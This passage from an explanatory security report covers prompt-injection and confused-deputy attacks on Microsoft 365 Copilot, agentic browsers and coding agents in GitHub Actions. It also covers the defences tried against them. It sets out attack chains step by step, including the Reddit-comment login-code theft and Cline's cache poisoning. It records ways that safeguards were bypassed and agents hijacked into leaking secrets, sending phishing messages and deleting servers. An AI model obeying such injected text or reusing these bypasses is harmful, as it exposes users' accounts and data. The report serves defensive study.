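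On the same day, Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Microsoft wrote in its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that it had "fully mitigated" the flaw and that users had nothing to install. It answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

The severity score comes from a standard formula called CVSS and ranges from 0 to 10. Scorers assess factors such as how hard the attack is, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly it could damage the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data. The EchoLeak record at GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a score of 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

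Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database agreed that the attack was easy, needed nothing from the victim and could expose a lot of private data. They disagreed on two settings in the scoring formula. Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the faulty component into other systems, and that it could slightly damage the accuracy of data. The database judged that it did neither. Changing the first setting alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the second accounts for the rest of the difference. Neither score supports Ravia's claim that the attack resulted in the "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, since the attack stole information and hardly altered any.

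Those settings don't show whether anyone has carried out the attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assesses that separately, and its June 14, 2025 entry for EchoLeak lists exploitation as "none". The GCVE page also includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026, about eighteen months after the fix, the estimate was 7.2%, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws. This forecast isn't evidence of an attack, and it is hard to interpret because the faulty version no longer runs anywhere.

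Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers. Aim also knew of no victims. Microsoft was in a good position to check, because the stolen text would have passed through its own Teams service, where unusual requests might have left traces. But its statement did not explain how it had checked, and outsiders can't examine its logs. An attack that hid its source from the victim would also have produced few complaints. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that there are no known victims, although I see no particular reason to suspect a hidden theft.

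Reddy and Gujral blur this distinction when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a live product. Aim made the attack work against the real Copilot, which is strong evidence of a flaw, but in the same paper they report no sign that criminals used it. The Instagram thefts, by contrast, used a crude method and had thousands of victims.

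### Which repair cuts which link

Reddy and Gujral also list which defences should stop which steps of the attack. A note on their table of defences refers to "our tests", but they ran no experiments, so their results are best read as reasoning about the design. The table below draws on their list and adds the main weakness of each defence.

| Repair | Link it cuts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
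| A better filter for incoming text | The email reaching the model | An attacker can reword the email |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | The model obeying the email | The model may ignore the marking |
| Leaving outside email out of searches on internal matters | The email and private text meeting in one context window | Copilot misses useful outside email |
| Removing every unapproved link and image from replies | The address reaching the browser | Data may leave by a route other than the reply |
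| A stricter content security policy | The browser's request, including the one through Teams | It controls only the browser |
| Asking the user before contacting an outside site | The final request | Users may approve out of habit |

The third repair addresses the cause most directly. Reddy and Gujral write that if Copilot never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects, EchoLeak would fail "by design", but their own table marks this defence as failing against zero-click theft. The written argument is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email that never enters its context window. But the protection ends when a user asks for a summary of new mail, which brings the stranger's text into the context window, possibly alongside private text from earlier in the chat. Information-flow rules like CaMeL's are more selective, since they limit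 where data can go based on where it came from.

Microsoft has published little about how it fixed EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral relay reports that Microsoft began removing some links and images from outside content and let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Closing the Teams route alone would have stopped the final version of EchoLeak, but an attacker could then have looked for another service on the permitted list.

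### The same weakness in 2026

Researchers did find other services. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the link contained instructions that Copilot treated as the user's own request. Copilot searched the victim's email and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text only once the reply was complete, but the browser displayed the reply as the model wrote it and had already requested the image by then. That request went to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which was on the permitted list and would fetch an image from any address.

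SearchLeak gave the attacker more choice than EchoLeak, because the instructions told Copilot what to search for. Its severity ratings are even harder to reconcile. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft labelled it critical but scored it 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. On the usual scale, 6.5 is only medium. The CVSS formula takes one point off a flaw like this if the victim has to click, which may explain the gap between the two scores.

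On December 3, 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three began with an email that got past Microsoft's injection filter, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how each got data out:

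- Copilot put private text in an image address, and Bing fetched it.
- Copilot created a document containing the address, and Microsoft's background systems visited it when they processed the file. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- Copilot ran a program that sent the data directly to an outside server, from an environment that Microsoft had meant to cut off from the internet.

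A stricter content security policy could have blocked only the Bing route, because the other two didn't involve the browser. The ability to create files and run code makes Copilot more useful, but it also gave attackers new ways to get data out. Keeping outside email out of the context window would have stopped all three routes.

The researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but three new attacks on the same product are good evidence for it. Microsoft does seem to fix flaws faster now. The researchers reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, and Microsoft fixed them between September 17 and November 15, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. Each fix took between four weeks and three and a half months. Cato knew of no affected customers, although TechRadar's *Hackers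 build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* called the research a "campaign" to steal data.

Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot had similar flaws. Varonis reported one, Reprompt, in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. Harper reported in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed* that it required a click and did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis later disclosed CoSnitch, which could also begin with a click on a malicious link. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, the attacker could also take data from Gmail, Google Drive or Google Calendar if the victim had connected them to Copilot. A related flaw let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they would remain even if the victim changed their password.

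People who keep their files with Google can therefore be exposed through another company's assistant. An earlier example is ShadowLeak, a 2025 flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for long research tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a hidden instruction in an email could make Deep Research search a connected Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker. Deep Research sent the data from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence of victims.

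Office assistants can also expose private files without an attacker. Copilot searches whatever a user has permission to open, which in many companies includes documents shared too widely years ago. Those documents were once hard to find, but an assistant can find them in response to a casual question. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, said the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, and Bargury gave no count. Microsoft has also acknowledged and fixed a bug that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, despite company policies meant to prevent it.

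## Browser agents that act in a user's logged-in accounts

A browser agent can use any website where its user is logged in, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot works mainly with what a company keeps in Microsoft's services. The agent reads pages, clicks, types and moves between sites in the user's own browser, so someone can ask it to book a hotel or clear out an inbox. Much of the security research concerns three products. Perplexity, an AI search company, released the browser Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released the browser ChatGPT Atlas that October. The third, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome (also called Claude in Chrome), is an extension that users add to Google's Chrome browser. It had passed seven million downloads by May 2026, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*.

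### The rule that keeps websites apart

When a user logs in to a bank's site, the site gives the browser a small piece of data called a cookie. The browser sends the cookie back with later requests so the bank can identify the user. People stay logged in to many sites at once this way. The *same-origin policy* lets code on a web page read data only from its own origin (roughly, its own web address), so a malicious page in one tab can't read the bank balance in another. Browsers have followed this rule since 1995 (Origo, *Súlyos biztonsági hibákat találtak népszerű böngészőkben*, 2026).

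The same-origin policy restricts code in web pages. It doesn't restrict the user, who can read a balance in one tab and type it into another, or a browser agent, which can do the same. Text from both pages enters the agent's context window, and the agent can type on either site. If an attacker gets an instruction into that context window and the agent follows it, the agent can copy data from one site to the other without violating the policy.

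Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for data transfers between websites in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. They found that existing browser agents frequently violate the same-origin policy, both under attack and in ordinary use. Users want some of the ordinary transfers, such as copying a flight time from an email into a calendar. A browser maker that applied the policy to agents unchanged would block those too.

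Origo also reports on a University of Washington study of seven AI browsers. Comet, Atlas, Claude for Chrome and Chrome with Google's Gemini had weaknesses that could let a malicious site steal data from other open sites. Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Brave's Leo and Firefox's AI Mode did better, though Firefox's was also the least capable. Perplexity and OpenAI objected that the researchers had not shown a complete attack, though other researchers had already shown one against Comet.

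### From a Reddit comment to a login code

Brave makes a browser that competes with Comet, and in the summer of 2025 it was developing its own browser agent. While looking at rival products, its researchers found a way to take over a Comet user's Perplexity account with a public comment. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the demonstration:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
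2. A Comet user opens the page and clicks a button to summarise it. Comet sends part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request.
3. The agent follows the comment. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads their email address.
4. The agent goes to a Perplexity login page and enters that address. The instructions add a full stop to the end of the site's name, which makes the browser treat it as a different site where the user isn't logged in yet. Perplexity emails the user a one-time code.
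5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code.
6. The agent posts the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker can then log in to the user's Perplexity account. The attack needs no further action from the user after they click the summary button. The attacker does not get the Gmail password, but the agent has the mailbox open, so the attacker could have used different instructions to request other messages.

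In the Instagram thefts, Meta's tool sent reset links to an address the thief had chosen. Perplexity sent its code to the right mailbox, but the account was still at risk because the agent could read that mailbox. Any service that verifies identity by email relies on only the owner being able to open the message. If an agent can open it too, an attacker can use a hostile comment on an unrelated site to reach the message through the agent.

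Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity made a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix appeared to work, so Brave published its findings on August 20. Brave then added a note that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

### A calendar invitation and a password vault

On March 3, 2026, Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a family of attacks on browser agents. The name comes from ClickFix, a scam that uses a fake error message to persuade someone to run a malicious command on their own computer. PleaseFix targets the agent instead of the person. Both attacks that Zenity described in March began with a calendar invitation to a Comet user.

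In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the attacker's meeting invitation was for a job interview, with believable names and an agenda. After many blank lines, it also included text that imitated a button and one of Comet's internal reminders. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, this text directed it to the attacker's website. The instructions there were in Hebrew because the researchers had found that Comet's safeguards were easier to bypass in a language other than English. The instructions presented a search through the folders on the user's computer as a treasure hunt. Comet opened a file of dummy passwords and sent the contents to the attacker's server by loading a web address that contained them.

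Zenity calls the technique "intent collision". The agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan, so it treats opening a private file as a step in accepting a meeting. The researchers refined the wording on their own accounts until it worked across many requests. A real attacker could refine an invitation the same way, then send it to the target just once. Zenity calls the result reliable but gives no success rate.

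The second attack used 1Password, a password manager that partners with Perplexity. Zenity Labs found that 1Password's browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours and would sign the user in to the 1Password website automatically. Following the instructions in the invitation, Comet opened the user's vault, revealed a stored password and sent it out in a web address. In a longer version of the attack, Comet changed the account's master password and also sent out the Secret Key, a code that 1Password requires on any new device. Two-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from logging in with the password and key, but would not have stopped Comet from reading passwords in a vault that was already open.

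Perplexity changed Comet's code so that the agent could no longer open files on the user's computer through "file://" addresses, as ordinary browsers can, whatever its instructions. Injected text might still mislead the agent, but it would no longer get the files. The change suggests that Michael Bargury was only half right when he said in Zenity's announcement that the problem was "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" and not a bug.

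Perplexity needed several attempts to fix the flaw, which Zenity reported in October 2025. Zenity received a fix to test in January 2026 and found within days that putting "view-source:" in front of the address bypassed the block. Perplexity closed that gap in February, but Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes another bypass, which added a false file extension to the address. Microsoft's link filter in Copilot had a similar weakness because it recognised only one way of writing a link.

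In August 2026, at the Black Hat security conference, Zenity extended the research to products from five makers. A comment on X led Atlas to send phishing messages to every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. Asking Claude in Chrome to summarise recent email was enough to start an attack that copied the Gmail inbox and shared the user's Google Drive files. The attack could also take over Slack and X accounts by reading the codes those services emailed, as in Brave's demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reported that the Atlas and Claude flaws remained unpatched, and that Anthropic had classed the reports on Claude as "informative". These were all demonstrations by researchers, and PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* says the work did not confirm widespread exploitation.

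### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In May 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Claude for Chrome. Claude for Chrome accepted prompts from any script running on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, even if another browser extension had put the script there. The other extension could therefore make Claude search the user's Gmail or share files from Google Drive. In July, Manifold Security described a way to start tasks in Claude for Chrome without writing any instructions for the model.

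Anthropic then limited outside scripts to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) lists them as three practice exercises, three tasks on the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google Doc. To start one, the user clicks a button on claude.ai. Browsers mark every click to show whether it came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check the mark. Another extension could add a matching button to the page and click it with six lines of code. The Hacker News confirmed the flaw in the code of the version current in July.

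This flaw is better described as a confused deputy, LayerX's name for the earlier flaw, than as indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classified it. Claude for Chrome has access to the user's mail, and it used that access for a program that had only imitated the user. Anthropic wrote the prompt that the model receives, and a real click would have produced the same text, so training the model to recognise hostile instructions would make no difference. The flaw was the same with all three Claude models that users could select. Manifold said that one line of code, rejecting clicks made by scripts, would fix it.

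By default, Claude asks for approval before it reads anything, but in a mode called "Act without asking", the forged task runs straight away. Manifold scored the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 with the default setting and 9.6 in that mode. The higher score probably overstates the danger. The victim must already have installed a malicious extension that can run scripts on claude.ai, a narrower condition than the "any browser extension" described by Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*. That extension can choose among nine tasks but can't write its own. The Hacker News explains how Claude would read the mail, but not how the attacker would then get hold of it.

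Manifold reported the flaw on May 21. Anthropic closed the report, saying the ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem, but the code was unchanged eight releases later and the flaw remained unpatched as of July 14. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude in Chrome was generally available, in a post cited by *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered research on extensions that could manipulate Claude and the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

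### Asking the user first

The most common safeguard is to ask the user before the agent does something serious. OpenAI's agents ask before completing a purchase or sending an email. Perplexity's Comet originally asked much less often. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents and their safety features, found that Comet carried on without approval once it had started a task. Perplexity made Comet stricter after Zenity's reports. Approval requests take up users' time, and an agent that stops at every step saves them little work.

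Confirmation stops some attacks. With the default setting in Claude for Chrome, Manifold's forged click only brings up an approval box. Zenity's researchers got Atlas to fill an Amazon basket and change the delivery address, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reports that Rufus needed no injected prompt. The safeguard covered Atlas's click on the final button, but not other ways of buying the same thing.

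Approval requirements can also fail to stop data theft. A maker might require approval for sending an email, but Comet sent out private files by loading a web page, which browser agents do all the time. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* reports that Comet displayed a warning in one version of the attack, but only after the data had left.

Attackers can also target the approval step. In May, Anthropic added permission prompts to deal with ClaudeBleed. AI Central reports that LayerX bypassed them within three hours by forcing the extension into "Act without asking" mode. Manifold found a related weakness in Claude's side panel, which skipped every permission check if its address contained a certain setting. No outsider could change that address at the time, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit the weakness.

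Even a permission prompt that appears on time protects users only if they read it. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks*, which relays Zenity's research, warns that users may get used to granting permission without looking closely, and that the agent may do more than they meant to approve. Careful users can be fooled too. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that the victim of a forged click may see only a normal-looking prompt. If someone often uses Claude for email, a request to read Gmail looks routine and doesn't show that another program started the task. Neither article has data on how often people approve such requests. Zenity says its attack on Claude worked even in "Ask before acting" mode.

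1Password's confirmation is stronger. Its extension can ask the user before filling in a password, in a pop-up that the browser agent can't see. Users can also turn off automatic sign-in to the 1Password website. Zenity Labs says the two settings together would have prevented its attack. But both were optional, and 1Password left automatic sign-in on by default, so people who never changed the settings remained exposed.

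### Logged-out browsing and Lockdown Mode

Makers can also limit the agent's access. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas launched with a "logged out mode", in which the agent browsed without the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users in control on sensitive sites. In December 2025 OpenAI was still advising people to use logged-out mode whenever a task didn't need an account.

Keeping the agent logged out directly applies the principle of least privilege. In Brave's attack, a logged-out agent would have found no account page to read and no open mailbox. It could still pick up false information from a hostile page, and some theft would still be possible, because Zenity's file attack used the computer's own folders and needed no login there. A logged-out agent can compare hotel prices, but it can't use a saved account to book a room or answer an email.

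OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented a stricter optional setting, Lockdown Mode, in February for organisations' most exposed staff, such as executives. OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off or limits images in answers, Deep Research, file downloads, live connections to other apps, and Agent Mode, the feature that acts on websites.

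Lockdown Mode addresses the lethal trifecta by removing ways to send data out. An injected instruction may still reach the model, perhaps in a stored page, and distort its answer, but the model has far fewer ways to pass a secret to an attacker. Turning off images, for instance, closes the kind of route that EchoLeak used. OpenAI published no attack tests with the announcement. The main reason to trust the setting is that ordinary software enforces it, so an attacker can't bypass it by persuading the model. Organisations can weaken it, because their administrators choose which apps and in-app actions remain available.

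OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which is reasonable advice for people who only chat. People who let a browser agent into their email face more risk, but they would have to give up the agent to turn on Lockdown Mode.

### A second model in Chrome

Brave suggested in 2025 that a browser should treat every action its model proposes as potentially unsafe and check it independently against the user's request. Google later built a version of this into Chrome. A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action the first model proposes and can reject it if it doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so hostile text on the page can't influence it directly.

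With a critic checking its steps, the user can keep using the agent and sees fewer prompts than if every step needed approval. Each check takes extra computing, though, and a cautious critic will sometimes block a legitimate step. The critic also has to judge what the user meant, which is difficult when the request was vague. OpenAI advises against broad requests, such as telling an agent to review all email and do whatever is needed, because they make it easier for hidden instructions to steer the agent.

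The outside evidence is encouraging but limited. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reported from Black Hat that Chrome with Gemini was the only one of the five products that did well. Zenity's researchers could not get it to access the user's local files, and they got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to reassemble. Google was also the only company to patch every flaw they reported. But the researchers got Gemini to delete a user's servers on Amazon's cloud service, and Gulf News reports that they considered Atlas the best protected. Neither article isolates the effect of the second model, so Chrome's other limits may have contributed as much to its result.

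Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard, which sets fixed limits on an agent by enforcing the same-origin policy on the data transfers the agent itself makes. They added it to BrowserOS, an open-source browser. In their tests, it enforced the policy while the agent remained useful and ran only slightly slower.

### A risk OpenAI does not expect to eliminate

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025) said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post compared it to scams aimed at people and set the more modest goal of making attacks harder and more expensive.

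OpenAI trained a language model to invent attacks so that it could find them before criminals did. The attacking model wrote an injection and sent it to a simulator, which showed how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's private reasoning. The model then revised the injection and tried again. In one example, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked Atlas to write an out-of-office reply, Atlas sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users, but did not publish how much more resistant it was. The only comparable early figure comes from Anthropic, which tested its browser agent without safeguards in August 2025 and found that 23.6% of attacks succeeded across 123 test cases. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is mostly of historical interest.

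Simon Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, was more pessimistic than OpenAI and expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and impossible to build safely. He and OpenAI agree that some attacks will get through but disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The comparison with scams only partly supports OpenAI's case. People live with fraud, but a scammer has to deceive victims one at a time, while an injection that works on one copy of an agent may work on many others.

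OpenAI kept the same position in later statements. In February 2026 it said the industry had not yet fully addressed the risks of some features that connect to the internet. It began labeling these features "Elevated Risk" and promised to remove the label from a feature once security had improved enough for general use. In August, responding to Zenity, it called prompt injection an area of active research and said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year.

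By then OpenAI was closing Atlas. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company said that the browser's last day would be August 9, 2026, and that its agent features were moving into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The replacement also supports logging in to accounts. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said Atlas's protections now covered the newer browsing features.

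## Coding agents that read messages from strangers

A coding agent is an AI agent that reads, writes and runs software. Programmers use these agents on their own computers, and many open-source projects also use them to read messages from the public. Hijacking a browser agent mainly endangers its user, but hijacking a project's agent can harm everyone who installs the project's software, because the agent may run on the same system that holds the passwords for publishing it. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding tool with five million installs. That person very probably got the password by hijacking the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports.

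### Bug reports and passwords in the same place

Cline and many other projects keep their code on GitHub, where each project has a *repository* that holds its files and their history. On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually open an *issue*, such as a bug report, or a *pull request*, which proposes a change to the code. The maintainers who run a project may get more of these than they can read, so some have an agent label new issues, answer simple questions or check proposed changes for security flaws.

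These agents often run in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. Each job, called a *workflow*, starts when something happens in the repository and runs on a temporary machine. Besides running agents, workflows test code and publish new versions. Many need *secrets*, which are passwords, keys and tokens that maintainers store with GitHub. An agent's workflow needs at least a key for paid access to the model, and usually a token for posting replies.

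This arrangement can easily contain Willison's lethal trifecta. The secrets are private data, the issue is untrusted text, and a public reply is a way to send the data out. Opening an issue can be enough to start the agent, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a victim to act. EchoLeak, by contrast, worked only once an employee asked Copilot a question.

### Guan's attacks on three companies' agents

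*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) demonstrates the problem on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, began with Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in pull requests. The tool pasted each pull request's title straight into the model's prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools and gave the agent every secret in the job. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to run commands, and Claude ran them and posted the results in a public comment as if they were a flaw in the code. Anthropic asked whether the method could expose anything more sensitive, and Guan used it to extract an Anthropic key and a GitHub token.

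Guan then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the other two agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action reads issues and the comments below them. The researchers wrote a comment that imitated a trusted section of the agent's instructions, and Gemini published its key.

GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to exploit because GitHub had added three protections in ordinary software. One removed secrets from the command line that the agent used, but the agent could still find them by inspecting other programs on the same machine. Another scanned outgoing code for anything that looked like a token, and Guan got past it by encoding the tokens. The third was a firewall that blocked unapproved sites but had to allow GitHub itself, so Copilot sent out the secrets in a pull request. The attack needed a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot, but the maintainer would have seen only a harmless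 request because Guan had put the instructions in a kind of comment that GitHub doesn't display.

These were demonstrations, and Guan reported no thefts. He noted that GitHub by default withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from an outsider's copy of the repository. An attack through a pull request therefore works only if the project has relaxed this rule. Such projects exist, but Guan did not estimate how many.

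Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw that it scored at 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Google paid him $1,337 and GitHub paid him $500. Anthropic blocked the command Guan had used to find the secrets, but he pointed out that a different command would do the same. He recommended listing the few tools an agent may use, because a list of forbidden tools will always have gaps.

### Why users needed to hear about the flaws

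Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies published an advisory, assigned a CVE, or responded to her questions.

Publishing matters more here than it did for EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected customers whether or not they had heard of it. A tool in GitHub Actions runs inside each project's workflow, in the version the maintainers chose. Some maintainers lock the tool to one version to keep out bad updates, but this also keeps out security fixes until they change the setting. Guan told Lyons he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version.

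An advisory gives these users a reason to update, and its list of affected versions lets security software check projects automatically. Cline later published an advisory for its unauthorised release, and OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) identifies the exact version. Users of Anthropic's tool would have had to notice a change in its documentation, which warned that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and was only for trusted pull requests.

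The companies have a case, because the CVE catalogue works best for faults that a new version fixes, and no update makes a language model immune to injection. GitHub called Guan's finding a known limitation of its design. But Anthropic changed its software in response to Guan's report, so users could have learned from an advisory which versions lacked the change and how to restrict the agent in the meantime.

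Settings that maintainers have copied are even harder to repair, because correcting the original does not correct the copies. RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Anthropic's official example of an issue-sorting workflow let any GitHub user start the agent. Many projects had copied the example. RyotaK showed that an attacker could use such a workflow to obtain a token for editing issues, wait for a trusted person to ask Claude for help in an issue, and rewrite the request before Claude read it. Claude would treat the new text as coming from the trusted person, and in that workflow it could obtain permission to change the code.

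RyotaK also found a flaw in the check meant to keep strangers out. By default, Anthropic's GitHub tool rejected requests from people who couldn't change the repository, but it accepted requests from any automated account, and anyone can create one. Because Anthropic used the tool on the tool's own repository, an attacker could have put malicious code into the tool and reached every project that used it. Anthropic fixed this flaw four days after RyotaK reported it in January 2026. Fixing the related problems took until April, and RyotaK received $4,800 in total. He reported that attackers had exploited variants of the bad settings before he published, and gave Cline as an example.

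### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

On December 21, 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude read every new issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it, and Claude could run commands on the machine. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, set out how a single issue could lead to the passwords for publishing Cline:

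1. The attacker opens an issue with a title that tells Claude to install a helper program. The program runs the attacker's code during installation, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
2. The code fills the project's *cache*, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. Once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the oldest files.
3. The code replaces the deleted files with altered ones, under the names that Cline's nightly release workflow will look for.
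4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow loads the altered files. The attacker's code now runs in a job that holds Cline's publishing tokens, and it copies them.

The workflow that read the issues had little worth stealing, just a key for the model and a GitHub token that couldn't change Cline's code. It was dangerous because it shared a cache with the release workflow. The tokens for nightly releases could also publish official versions, because the marketplaces for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher, and npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, tied Cline's token to a package that contained both kinds of release. Cline may have thought the nightly tokens were less valuable than those for official releases.

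Khan tested the first step on his own copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in the title every time. He inferred the remaining steps from Cline's public settings and his earlier research on caches. This was strong evidence that the attack would work, but Khan did not confirm it by taking Cline's tokens.

### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach the company. He received only a ticket number. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

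Cline then replaced its tokens, but when replacing the one for npm, staff deleted the wrong token, according to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. On February 10 an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline assured him the next day that it had revoked everything.

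At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later. In those eight hours, people and automated systems downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity, cited in The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). The number of affected people is probably lower, since one person or company can download a package many times.

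The intruder had added one instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a popular personal AI agent, and left the Cline program itself unchanged. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. But the intruder could have used the same instruction to install a program that steals passwords.

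### How the thief probably got the token

Cline and Khan agree that someone used a stolen token, but the evidence about how it was stolen is less direct. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly release workflow between January 31 and February 3. The failures matched the traces left by Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He thought the issue-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also describes the method of theft as unconfirmed, and Rizwan wrote only that an attacker "could" have used the agent.

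A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, is more definite and traces the theft to a GitHub account named "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i". According to the investigation, the person behind the account found Khan's public test before Khan announced the flaw, then hijacked Claude to steal the secrets. That fits the failures Khan saw, and none of the reports offers another route. The theft therefore very probably began with a hijacked agent, though the person's identity and motive remain unclear.

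The dates also help in judging whether Khan was right to publish. The suspicious failures came before his post, so the post can't have caused them. He ran his test where others could see it, which may have given the thief the idea. But Cline had received his report a month before the first failure, and turning off one workflow would have closed this route of attack. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable" and promised a formal process for handling reports.

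### How one stolen token reaches thousands of machines

Programmers usually build programs partly from ready-made *packages*, which they download from a registry such as npm and which often depend on other packages. A package can include a script that runs automatically during installation, which is how Cline 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw. Someone who steals a publishing token can therefore carry out a *supply-chain attack* by uploading one malicious version, which the registry distributes to everyone who installs or updates the package.

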